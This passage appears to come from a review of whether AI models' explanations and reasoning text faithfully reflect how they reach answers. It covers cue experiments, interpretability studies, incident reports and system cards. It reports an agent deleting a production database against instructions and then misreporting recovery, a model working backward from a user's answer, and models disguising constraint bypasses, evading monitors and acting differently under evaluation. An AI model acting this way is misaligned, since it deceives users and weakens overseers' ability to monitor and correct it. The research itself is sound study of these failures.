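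Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this pattern using causal mediation analysis, which separates a cue's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning text. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 0.10 when it sees no cue and uses reasoning written without the cue. If the cue is added but the reasoning stays the same, the probability is 0.40. If the cue is left out but the model uses reasoning it wrote with the cue present, the probability is 0.55. The direct effect is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the effect through the reasoning text is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

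Those numbers are invented. In the real experiment, the professor cue had a significant effect through the reasoning text for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the text never mentioned the professor. When tags revealed the supposed answer, the direct effect was generally larger. The results were less uniform for Qwen 3 32B, a larger reasoning model. With the tags, its reasoning text lowered the probability of the suggested answer.

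The paper concludes that many of the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. I think this is right about the arguments in the texts, but less reassuring about the texts as explanations. By the definition used here, an explanation is unfaithful about a factor if it omits that factor and the factor changed the answer. A user who reads three good arguments for C and nothing about the professor has been misled about why the model chose C, even if each argument had some influence.

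Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of several responses would mention the cue. This probability rose steadily with the number of responses, and for Gemma and the professor cue it was close to 90% with 16. They argue that the rise suggests incomplete reporting, since a truly unfaithful model would not mention the cue in any number of responses. However, the probability of at least one mention can never fall as responses are added. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that omits the cue from 87% of its responses, and a chatbot's user normally sees only one response.

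Their comparison of cues is more informative. For the three small models, the probability barely rose with more attempts when the cue was a tag or a black square marking an answer. The models hardly ever mentioned these cues, so asking again would not have revealed them.

The judge in this study was also unreliable. It agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it flagged as mentioning the cue actually did, and it found only 31% of the texts that mentioned it. The researchers repeated the first part of their analysis on texts that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

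In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness metrics, one of them from Madsen and colleagues, to choose worked examples with the most faithful self-explanations to give language models. The metrics often disagreed substantially, so they selected different examples. Choosing by faithfulness improved the models' accuracy slightly on average, but it sometimes made it worse, depending on the metric, the task and the model. The explanations justified correct answers that the researchers had supplied after the model got the question wrong, so the study shows more about the metrics than about how faithfully models explain their own answers.

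### Newer and larger models

A planted cue gives researchers something to score only if it changes the model's answer. As models become more capable, they make fewer of the mistakes that these tests rely on, until too few cases remain to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company writes that it does "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

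Young's results suggest that cues still change some models' answers. On average across the six cues, his 12 models switched to the suggested wrong answer between 20.2% and 44.6% of the time. But the cues were blunt, and the subtlest one, which moved the wrong answer to the first position in the list, influenced only 186 of about 6,000 answers. Using stronger cues can keep the test usable, but it also makes the test less like the influences that users are likely to meet.

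The remaining cases may also be unrepresentative. A model is probably easiest to sway on questions it finds hard, so two models swayed by different cues on different questions are evaluated on different cases. If a newer model mentions cues more often than an older one, this may be because only obvious cues still sway it.

The findings on model size conflict:

- Siegel and colleagues found that larger models scored higher within each family, and that models with better task accuracy scored higher on every metric they tried.
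- Young found almost no relationship. Differences in size accounted for about 7% of the variation between his models, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.
- GPT-3.5 scored higher than two more advanced models in Matton and colleagues' study, though not by a clear margin.

The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense tasks, where they note that an accurate model can probably give explanations that are both plausible and faithful. If larger models more often answer such questions for sensible reasons, their sensible explanations will more often be true, even if the models are no better at reporting their reasons. Matton and colleagues chose social bias questions because a model might answer them for reasons that nobody would find acceptable, in which case a sensible explanation would be false.

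Siegel and colleagues warn that tests on ordinary tasks could overestimate how faithful models are when it matters most. They suggest studying tasks that a model can perform perfectly only by using information it has been told to ignore. If the model uses that information, an explanation that follows the instructions would have to leave out what produced the answer. Sun proposes a framework for examining how reliable existing faithfulness metrics are for reasoning text.

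## Evidence from inside the model

Most of the tests so far change what a model reads or writes and then check its answer, so they don't show what the model computed in between. Researchers can now observe and alter part of that computation and compare it directly with the reasons a model gives. They have done this for only a few kinds of task. The model's account was wrong in some of them, and in others its report depended on its internal state only some of the time.

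### What the comparison takes

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called its activity, and passes them through layers that each update them, until the last layer produces the next word. To compare a stated reason with this activity, researchers first need a hypothesis about which parts of the activity led to the answer. They then suppress or replace those parts and check whether the answer changes as predicted, because activity can accompany an answer without causing it. Finally, they ask the model how it reached the answer and compare its account with what they found.

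In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They could then graph which features had activated which others for a given answer.

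### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contained two paths that ran in parallel:

- The approximate path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrived at a sum that ends in 5.

Haiku answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got that answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer within this conversation and found the same features active, with no carrying.

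Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the school method, but it learned to add through whatever internal adjustments made its answers more accurate. Nothing in this process required its explanation to match its computation.

The researchers tested the last-digit path on a different prompt, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, Haiku in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the feature affects the last digit as labeled. They had analyzed two-digit addition in a companion paper.

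The example shows that a model can do a task correctly and give a fluent but false account of its method. But it covers only one sum, one model and one way of asking. Haiku's account was also partly right, since the model has memorised sums of single digits and used one here. The false part is the carrying, and the only evidence against it is that no carrying appears in the graph, which captures only part of the computation.

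Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, which also differs from the method taught in school.

### True and false working

Lindsey and colleagues also used their graphs to check reasoning text. In one case, Haiku was finding the square root of 0.64, and the text gave the square root of 64 as the starting point. The graph showed that the model had used it.

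Haiku did worse with the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one reply it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another, the user asked it to multiply the cosine by 5 and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph indicated that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result as a step towards the answer.

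Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number that the user suggested, the reasoning about the cosine ended at the new number each time, while the square root stayed correct.

Changing the suggested number would alone have revealed the user's influence, without access to the model's activity. The graph also shows how that influence worked. However, the researchers already suspected what they would find, and they acknowledge that testing a strong suspicion is easier than auditing a model without one.

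### Preferences that researchers put there

For most decisions, nobody knows the model's true reasons in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to have reasons that the researchers had chosen.

They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the "right" choice was the option with the higher score:

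score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each decision-maker but never the weights. The models then made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated closely with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini).

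In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table shows how strongly the reported weights correlated with the weights the model used.

| Model that reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, after practice at reporting other decision-makers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

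The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights before the practice and 55% after it. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

Common sense can't explain these results. A preference for low ceilings was as likely as one for high ceilings, and the original models, which could rely only on common sense, did little or no better than chance. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation.

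Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose by certain weights may have taught the models to report those weights as a side effect. The test has a known correct answer, but it doesn't examine the model's internal activity, and a weighted sum that fits the choices well may not be how the model makes them.

Practice also improved reports of preferences that the models had without special training, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more relevant to ordinary use but harder to interpret, because the weights on these preferences weren't random and a model could also score well by guessing what such a person would usually want.

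### Concepts planted in a model's activity

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed Claude models' activity directly. To isolate the concept of bread, for example, he recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the result to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

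A correct answer isn't enough to show introspection. The injection might simply make "bread" the likeliest next word, so that a model that had started to write "I am thinking about" would finish with it. Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for a self-report:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would produce a different report.
- That influence must run inside the model and not through text it has already written.
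- The model must register the state internally before or while reporting it, and not just feel a pull towards a word.

He acknowledges that his evidence for the last condition is only indirect. To get that evidence, he counted a reply as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the word.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. This suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3%, so guessing can't account for the successes.

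To check whether the injections merely made Opus more inclined to answer yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions. The injections didn't increase its yes answers. He also tested whether Opus might be claiming injections because that was the easiest way to talk about the planted word. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

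These successes came under favourable conditions, since the prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts. When Lindsey only asked whether Opus was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Opus sometimes denied an injection in words that the injection had clearly influenced. For example, when the injected concept was "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean was calm.

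Even a successful report may contain invented details. When the concept was "constellations", Opus described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. Lindsey's test can confirm that the model detected a concept and identified it correctly, but it can't confirm the rest of the description.

A model can also detect an injection without identifying it. When the injected changes were random and had no known meaning, Opus noticed 9 out of 100 at high strength, but the words it named showed no pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a similar prompt, scores detection both on its own and together with identification.

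Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a chatbot to explain its reply. He inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus's replies, where it made no sense, and Opus called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, Opus said the word was intentional. This self-report depended on the model's internal state, as the second condition requires, but it was still wrong about how the reply was produced, because Opus had not written the word.

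### What a model can put into words

Much of a model's activity may simply be unavailable for report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding the part that a model can put into words. It starts with the average effect of a small change in one layer's activity on the final layer:

J = average of (∂h_final at position t′ / ∂h at position t), for t′ at or after t

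Here h is the activity in the chosen layer, h_final is the activity in the last layer, and the positions are places in the text. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activity by J and converting the result into scores for words gives a list of words ranked by how strongly that activity disposes the model to write them, now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts that the model could express in general, even if it isn't about to.

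In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Their method showed "soccer" in the model's internal activity just before the answer. When they replaced that part of the activity with the equivalent for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the representations of various concepts into the part that this method finds and the rest. The first part typically made up only 6% to 7% of a representation's variance. When they replaced this part with the corresponding part from another concept, that other concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. Some advantage was to be expected because the method selects activity for its effect on words, but it was not obvious in advance that the rest would have so little effect.

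The same information can influence a model's behaviour without going through the reportable part. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, changing the reportable part altered the model's answer about how many characters a line contained, but not where it broke the next line.

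Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between planning where to go shopping and controlling one's breathing. A model's description of what it is doing could therefore come from activity that plays no part in doing it. But in the experiments the model was asked for facts, such as the language of a passage, so whether the same happens when a model gives reasons is untested.

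In other tasks, the reportable part did help produce the answer. To give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model must first identify the spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such replacements changed the answer as intended 70% of the time.

When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, intermediate results also appeared in order, first 21, then 42 and finally 49. Perhaps a model can report the results of its steps but not how it carried out each one. That would fit Haiku's false account of a single addition, although the experiments involved different models.

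The researchers also made Sonnet report an injected thought when there was none. They began its reply with a claim to have detected one, and the most likely next word was "elephant". Their method showed that "elephant" had already been active while the model read the question. The word therefore reflected something inside the model, even though the claim that it had been injected was false.

### Training a model to describe its own computation

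Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether training can improve such reports. They used interpretability methods, which analyse a model's internal workings, to produce correct answers to three types of question:

- What kind of text activates a certain feature?
- How would the output change if activity from another input replaced part of the model's activity?
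- How would the answer change without a hint in the prompt, such as "Hint: B"?

The researchers trained one copy of a model to answer these questions about the original, and a different model on the same answers. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, the copy should do better than the other model. The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right when the target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

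| Model that predicted the outcome | After replacing activity | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about half. This matches the planted-cue studies, in which models often failed to mention the cue that had influenced their answers. The trained copy did far better, so a model that gives poor self-reports may still be able to learn to give good ones.

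The copy's lead over Llama is large, but it may not come from inspecting its own workings. A copy of Qwen has much the same knowledge and habits as the original, so it could work out how it would answer the question without the hint and report that. Plunkett and colleagues call this self-simulation and consider it a very limited form of introspection.

On the questions about features, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, its trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions, while the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activity. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better the more its activity resembles the target's. These results suggest that a closely related model can have nearly the same access to the target's features as the target itself.

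Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested the same two models on far more varied questions. Li and colleagues had used multiple-choice questions with one type of hint, so the advantage may be specific to narrow tasks.

### Inside knowledge or a good guess

Someone who knew arithmetic but had never examined Haiku would also have described carrying the one. A model can likewise infer a plausible reason from a question and its answer without using any information about its internal computation. Li and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether apparent introspection is more than this kind of inference.

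The injection experiments are the hardest to explain under this objection. Nothing in the conversation revealed the planted word, and Opus had to report the injection before writing anything that could reveal the word. An outsider also could not have guessed the random weights, though training on the choices may have taught the model to report them as well. So there is a reasonable case that models have some access to some of their internal states.

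This evidence makes a weaker case for trusting a chatbot's reasons. Opus missed most injections, and GPT-4o needed practice to report its weights well. In both studies, the researchers also chose internal states that a model couldn't guess. When a user asks why a chatbot recommended a certain town, the chatbot can nearly always guess a plausible reason, and the user can't tell from the reply whether it guessed. This is consistent with the prediction tests, in which models' own explanations helped only slightly more than explanations written by other models.

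### What the methods leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples are successes. Their substitute for the model also doesn't account for some of the model's activity. If a stated reason doesn't appear in the graph, the reason may be false, or the graph may be incomplete.

The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text, because they take its pattern as given. In the cosine example, they show what Haiku did with the user's number but not why it used the number at all, which is probably what the user would most want to know.

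Interventions don't remove all doubt about a graph. The researchers' technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier features agree with the graph automatically. They consider changes in the model's output the most important check.

The method for finding reportable concepts covers only those that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Swapping number words often failed to change the answer as intended. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the reportable part or represents them there in a form the method doesn't detect.

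Anthropic also ran the addition, injection and reportability studies on its own Claude models. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal activity of those models, so they can try the same methods on open models but can't directly check Anthropic's findings.

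## Case reports and developers' own documentation

People who use a chatbot at work can't inspect its internal activity and rarely run controlled experiments on it. They can ask it why it did something, and occasionally events show whether the answer was true. Journalists have documented a few such cases. Developers also publish some of what they know about their models' reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning text of its new flagship model had become less informative.

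### The database that Replit's agent called lost

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code in response to chat messages. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent deleted a live company database with thousands of entries during a code freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible, according to his post reproduced by the AI Incident Database. But the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually, though the reports agree that he got it back. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups.

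Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The false answer is consistent with both explanations. The Stack quotes a description of rollbacks that explicitly includes database changes, but that description refers to the development environment, where programmers try things out. The agent had deleted data from the production database, which the live application used.

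When Lemkin pressed the agent about its actions, it replied that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", had "panicked" and had run database commands without permission. A log of the commands would show what the agent ran, and Masad confirmed that it had deleted production data. But "panicked" describes what went on inside the model, and none of these reports contains evidence for or against that. People often say they panicked after a serious mistake, so a model trained on human text could produce the word whatever had happened inside it.

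Masad wrote in response that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data, and Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. Whatever led the agent to run the command, it could do this damage only because it had access to the production database, a cause that its reported explanation leaves out.

### Grok's reasons for its suspension

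On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had seen X's standard suspension notice, but Grok at first wrongly dismissed reports of the suspension. It attributed the screenshots to a glitch in July, according to Al Bawaba's *Elon Musk Grok chatbot faces brief suspension drama on X* (2025). NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* reports that Grok called the claim false.

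When users asked why X had suspended it, Grok gave several reasons:

- It had said that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza, as RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) and other outlets quote it.
- "Pro-Israel users" had flagged it for hate speech, according to posts collected by BOOM.
- There had been a technical bug.
- Users had reported incorrect answers to X.

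Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory answers from Grok. The first two reasons could both be true, but a technical bug and a penalty for hate speech are competing explanations, so at least one of the answers was probably wrong.

It is still unclear which explanation was wrong. Gizmodo reports that X vaguely mentioned "inappropriate posts", while RTHK reports that there was no official explanation. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason. He had an interest in playing the incident down, so his statement doesn't establish the cause either.

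Musk's second remark is plausible, however, because X decided to suspend the account. The model could not have found X's reason by examining its own computation, even with perfect access to it. It would have needed a message from X or a reliable report. Asking a chatbot why its account was suspended is therefore not a request for a self-explanation, unlike asking a travel assistant why it recommended a certain town, where the answer depends on the model's computation.

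*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier dispute about Grok that also concerned human decisions. The engineer blamed the former employee after Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. If someone at the company causes a chatbot's behaviour, the company's records are a better source for the reason than the chatbot's reply, although the company may also have reasons to blame a particular person.

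The claims that proved false in the Replit and Grok cases were therefore about the world. Neither case includes an explanation of the model's own process that someone checked and found false. Haiku's claim to have carried the one when adding is better evidence that models can explain their own process falsely, because researchers had traced the computation.

The cases show that deployed chatbots have given confident, false answers about their own actions and circumstances when users had a practical need for the truth. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because journalists are more likely to report a deleted database than a correct answer about a backup, and nobody has counted the conversations in which users asked similar questions.

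### What users see of the reasoning

Some products show users the model's reasoning text as well as its reply. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, a document describing the model and the results of its safety tests, states that users can see the model's whole thought process in the vast majority of cases, but that the faithfulness of this text is uncertain. In rare cases, when the text is very long, a second instance of the model is involved.

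This differs from Palod and colleagues' statement that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries. Displays vary by product and model, and companies can change them, so a study of reasoning text needs to specify which version its participants saw.

A summary adds another step at which an explanation can lose information. The reasoning text may already omit something that influenced the answer, and the summary may leave out more. In a hypothetical example, if a model's reasoning text mentions an influential cue in 70% of cases and the summary keeps 80% of these mentions, a user would see the cue in 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of cases.

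The second step is easier to check than the first because anyone with both texts can compare them, much as Nguyen and colleagues compared SimXAI's replies with the output of its functions. A user who receives only the summary can't make this comparison.

### Reading transcripts when the tests stop working

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* explains that the company had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness for that model, because its earlier tests relied on subtle misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly showed. Anthropic instead reviewed a significant subset of transcripts from late in training and a smaller set of conversations in which an automated auditor had tested the model and the model had reasoned at length. The reasoning was consistently legible and relevant, and Anthropic found no case in which it was highly surprising or clearly misleading about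 what the model did next. Anthropic therefore expected the reasoning to be "reasonably faithful", enough to be useful for safety, although it acknowledged that models' reasoning is often misleading in limited ways.

Such a review can catch a model that writes one thing and does another, but it is much less likely to catch reasoning that leads sensibly to an answer and omits what prompted that answer, such as a professor's remark. A reviewer who looks for surprising reasoning is partly judging plausibility, so finding no surprises is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

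The card also describes a more direct test of whether the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated. Anthropic found that internal activity associated with fake or artificial scenarios grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed this kind of activity, harmful behaviour sometimes increased, depending on the scenario and on what they suppressed. Recognising an evaluation therefore seems to have influenced the model's behaviour, and someone reading only the reasoning text would miss this influence whenever the model didn't mention it.

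Outside readers have raised a similar concern about a later model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitoring reasoning text misses any reasoning that never appears in it. It also argues that Anthropic expresses more confidence in some conclusions than its methods justify, though it praises the card's honesty about its limits and doesn't conclude that the model is unsafe.

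### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI measures a related property called monitorability, which is how well an observer can infer certain facts about a model's behaviour from the text the model produces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. GPT-6 Astra performs a task.
2. Another model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. It sees only the reasoning text, only the actions and final replies, or everything.
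3. OpenAI compares the monitor's answer with a grader's verdict on what happened.

Some of the questions are about whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer. Others are about which steps Astra took to solve a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its output has a measurable property, such as gaming the test in a coding task.

The score, g-mean², combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of other cases that it correctly clears. The name refers to the square of their geometric mean, which is their product:

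g-mean² = TPR × TNR

For example, a monitor that flags 80% of hint-driven answers and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it leaves none of the others unflagged.

Monitorability resembles simulatability because in both, an observer reads the text and makes a judgement that can prove wrong. It differs from faithfulness because a monitor may still judge correctly from a misleading text by picking up on an incidental clue. A text can also be accurate but too short for the monitor to learn anything from it.

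### Less evidence in Astra's reasoning

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over the tests, Astra's reasoning text was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap was smaller for longer texts. Monitors that saw everything also did worse with Astra at most lengths, but monitors that saw only actions and replies did better.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning texts that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning texts more often. When an explanation is missing, readers have nothing to check, though they aren't given a false account either. OpenAI suggests that Astra has less of a tendency to write out its reasoning and less need to.

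Length doesn't explain the whole decline in monitorability, because in two of the tests Astra's reasoning remained less monitorable than Sol's even when OpenAI compared longer texts of similar length. The change OpenAI planted shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the reasoning text seemed independent of that change. Earlier studies with planted cues found the same kind of omission in older models.

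In one of these two tests, which used health questions, Astra's final replies mentioned the planted information more often than Sol's did. OpenAI counts this as a clear improvement in faithfulness. Young had found that reasoning texts mentioned cues far more often than replies did. A model can evidently become more open about an influence in its replies while its reasoning text becomes less informative about it, so testing only one can give the wrong impression of what users learn.

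On coding tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a constraint, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says Astra's wording is not necessarily deliberate but is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. Readers who rate explanations for plausibility might prefer wording like Astra's.

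OpenAI warns against reading too much into some individual scores. Several differences in scores arose because the monitor misjudged Sol's reasoning or disagreed with the grader. In one test, Astra's actions were easier to monitor only because it hid a forbidden act less skilfully than Sol did, so a higher score doesn't always mean that a model is more candid.

### Being able to hide reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can control its reasoning text better than Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra evaded monitoring in some tests where it was instructed to. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But Astra also produced shorter, less informative reasoning texts in tests where it wasn't asked to hide anything.

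Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, similarly reports that the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning text contains and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. The caution is reasonable, since a model that can alter its reasoning text on request might not do so in ordinary use. To find out how faithful that text usually is, researchers would have to test the model without asking it to hide anything.

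These reports have some credibility because OpenAI and Anthropic gain little by announcing that their models may be harder to monitor. But each company selected its own tests, and a failure in a test doesn't show how often users will encounter it. The table of contents in Anthropic's card lists a section on how well the model controls its reasoning text but none on reasoning faithfulness, while OpenAI reports both control and monitorability. Readers therefore can't use the cards to tell which company's model gives more faithful explanations.

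OpenAI used Sol to monitor both Astra and Sol, which may also affect its comparison. According to the critique of the Opus 4.8 card, evaluators from the same family as the model they evaluate may share its assumptions. If Sol understands its own reasoning better than Astra's, some of the measured decline could be due to the monitor. Repeating the tests with another company's monitor would show how much.

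The decline doesn't continue a steady trend from earlier models. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi describes that OpenAI model's monitorability as mostly similar to that of past models. Astra, however, has a new design called a looped transformer, which can pass its activity through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. This lets it do more computation without putting any of it into text.

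Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this design had not necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. But they feared that competitors would copy it and take it further, until people could not understand a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

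## Comparing what readers believe with what the model did

OpenAI's monitors read a reasoning text and infer what the model did, and OpenAI checks whether they are right. Human readers make the same kind of inference from explanations. To find out how often readers are right, researchers have to measure both what they conclude from an explanation and how the model behaved. In the most direct test so far, readers did little better than chance. Other studies found that self-explanations resemble the reasons people would give, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is describing itself or imitating people.

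### Picking the sentence that mattered

Readers of a reasoning text tend to see it as a chain in which one sentence leads to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether they see the right links. They used 15 simple maths problems that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B always solved. The test had four steps:

1. A model solved a problem, and the researchers split its reasoning text into sentences.
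2. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again from the remaining text.
3. Another language model rated how similar the old and new targets were. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers discarded the cases in between.
4. Readers saw the problem, the text up to the target and four marked sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. They had to pick that one.

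In symbols, sentence c influences target t if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c),

where M is the next sentence the model writes, q is the problem, and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The model always chose the likeliest next word, so only the deletion could cause a difference. The sentence just before the target was never an option, because a model that loses its last sentence tends to write it again.

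One problem concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. How many metres does he run in a week? The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers could choose from these earlier sentences:

| Option | Sentence in the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of all the numbers in the problem |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
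| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

As a hint, readers also saw that without the influential sentence, the target would have started with "So first, maybe I should find ...". The right answer is C, although B looks like the natural choice because it contains the 60 metres.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. They answered 29.0% correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who spent longer on a question were no more likely to answer it correctly. Those with a scientific background or more experience with AI did no better than the others.

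According to the body of the paper, the readers' most popular answer was right for 40% of the questions, slightly more often than individual readers were. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time, though the abstract gives 42% for questions with high agreement.

The average combines two very different results. Readers were right 37.8% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% with Qwen, which is below chance. With 80 readers, that shortfall is too consistent to be bad luck, so readers must have followed some rule that led them away from the right answer on the Qwen questions. They may have preferred sentences with facts and numbers, as the sprint example suggests.

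### Why a filler sentence can be the right answer

The test counts any change to the next sentence as influence, even if the change does not affect the model's answer. Without sentence C, the model would have started planning instead of restating the length of a sprint. Either way, it could still multiply 3 by 3 by 60 and get 540. Levy and colleagues regenerated only the target sentence, so they did not test whether deleting a sentence changed the final answer.

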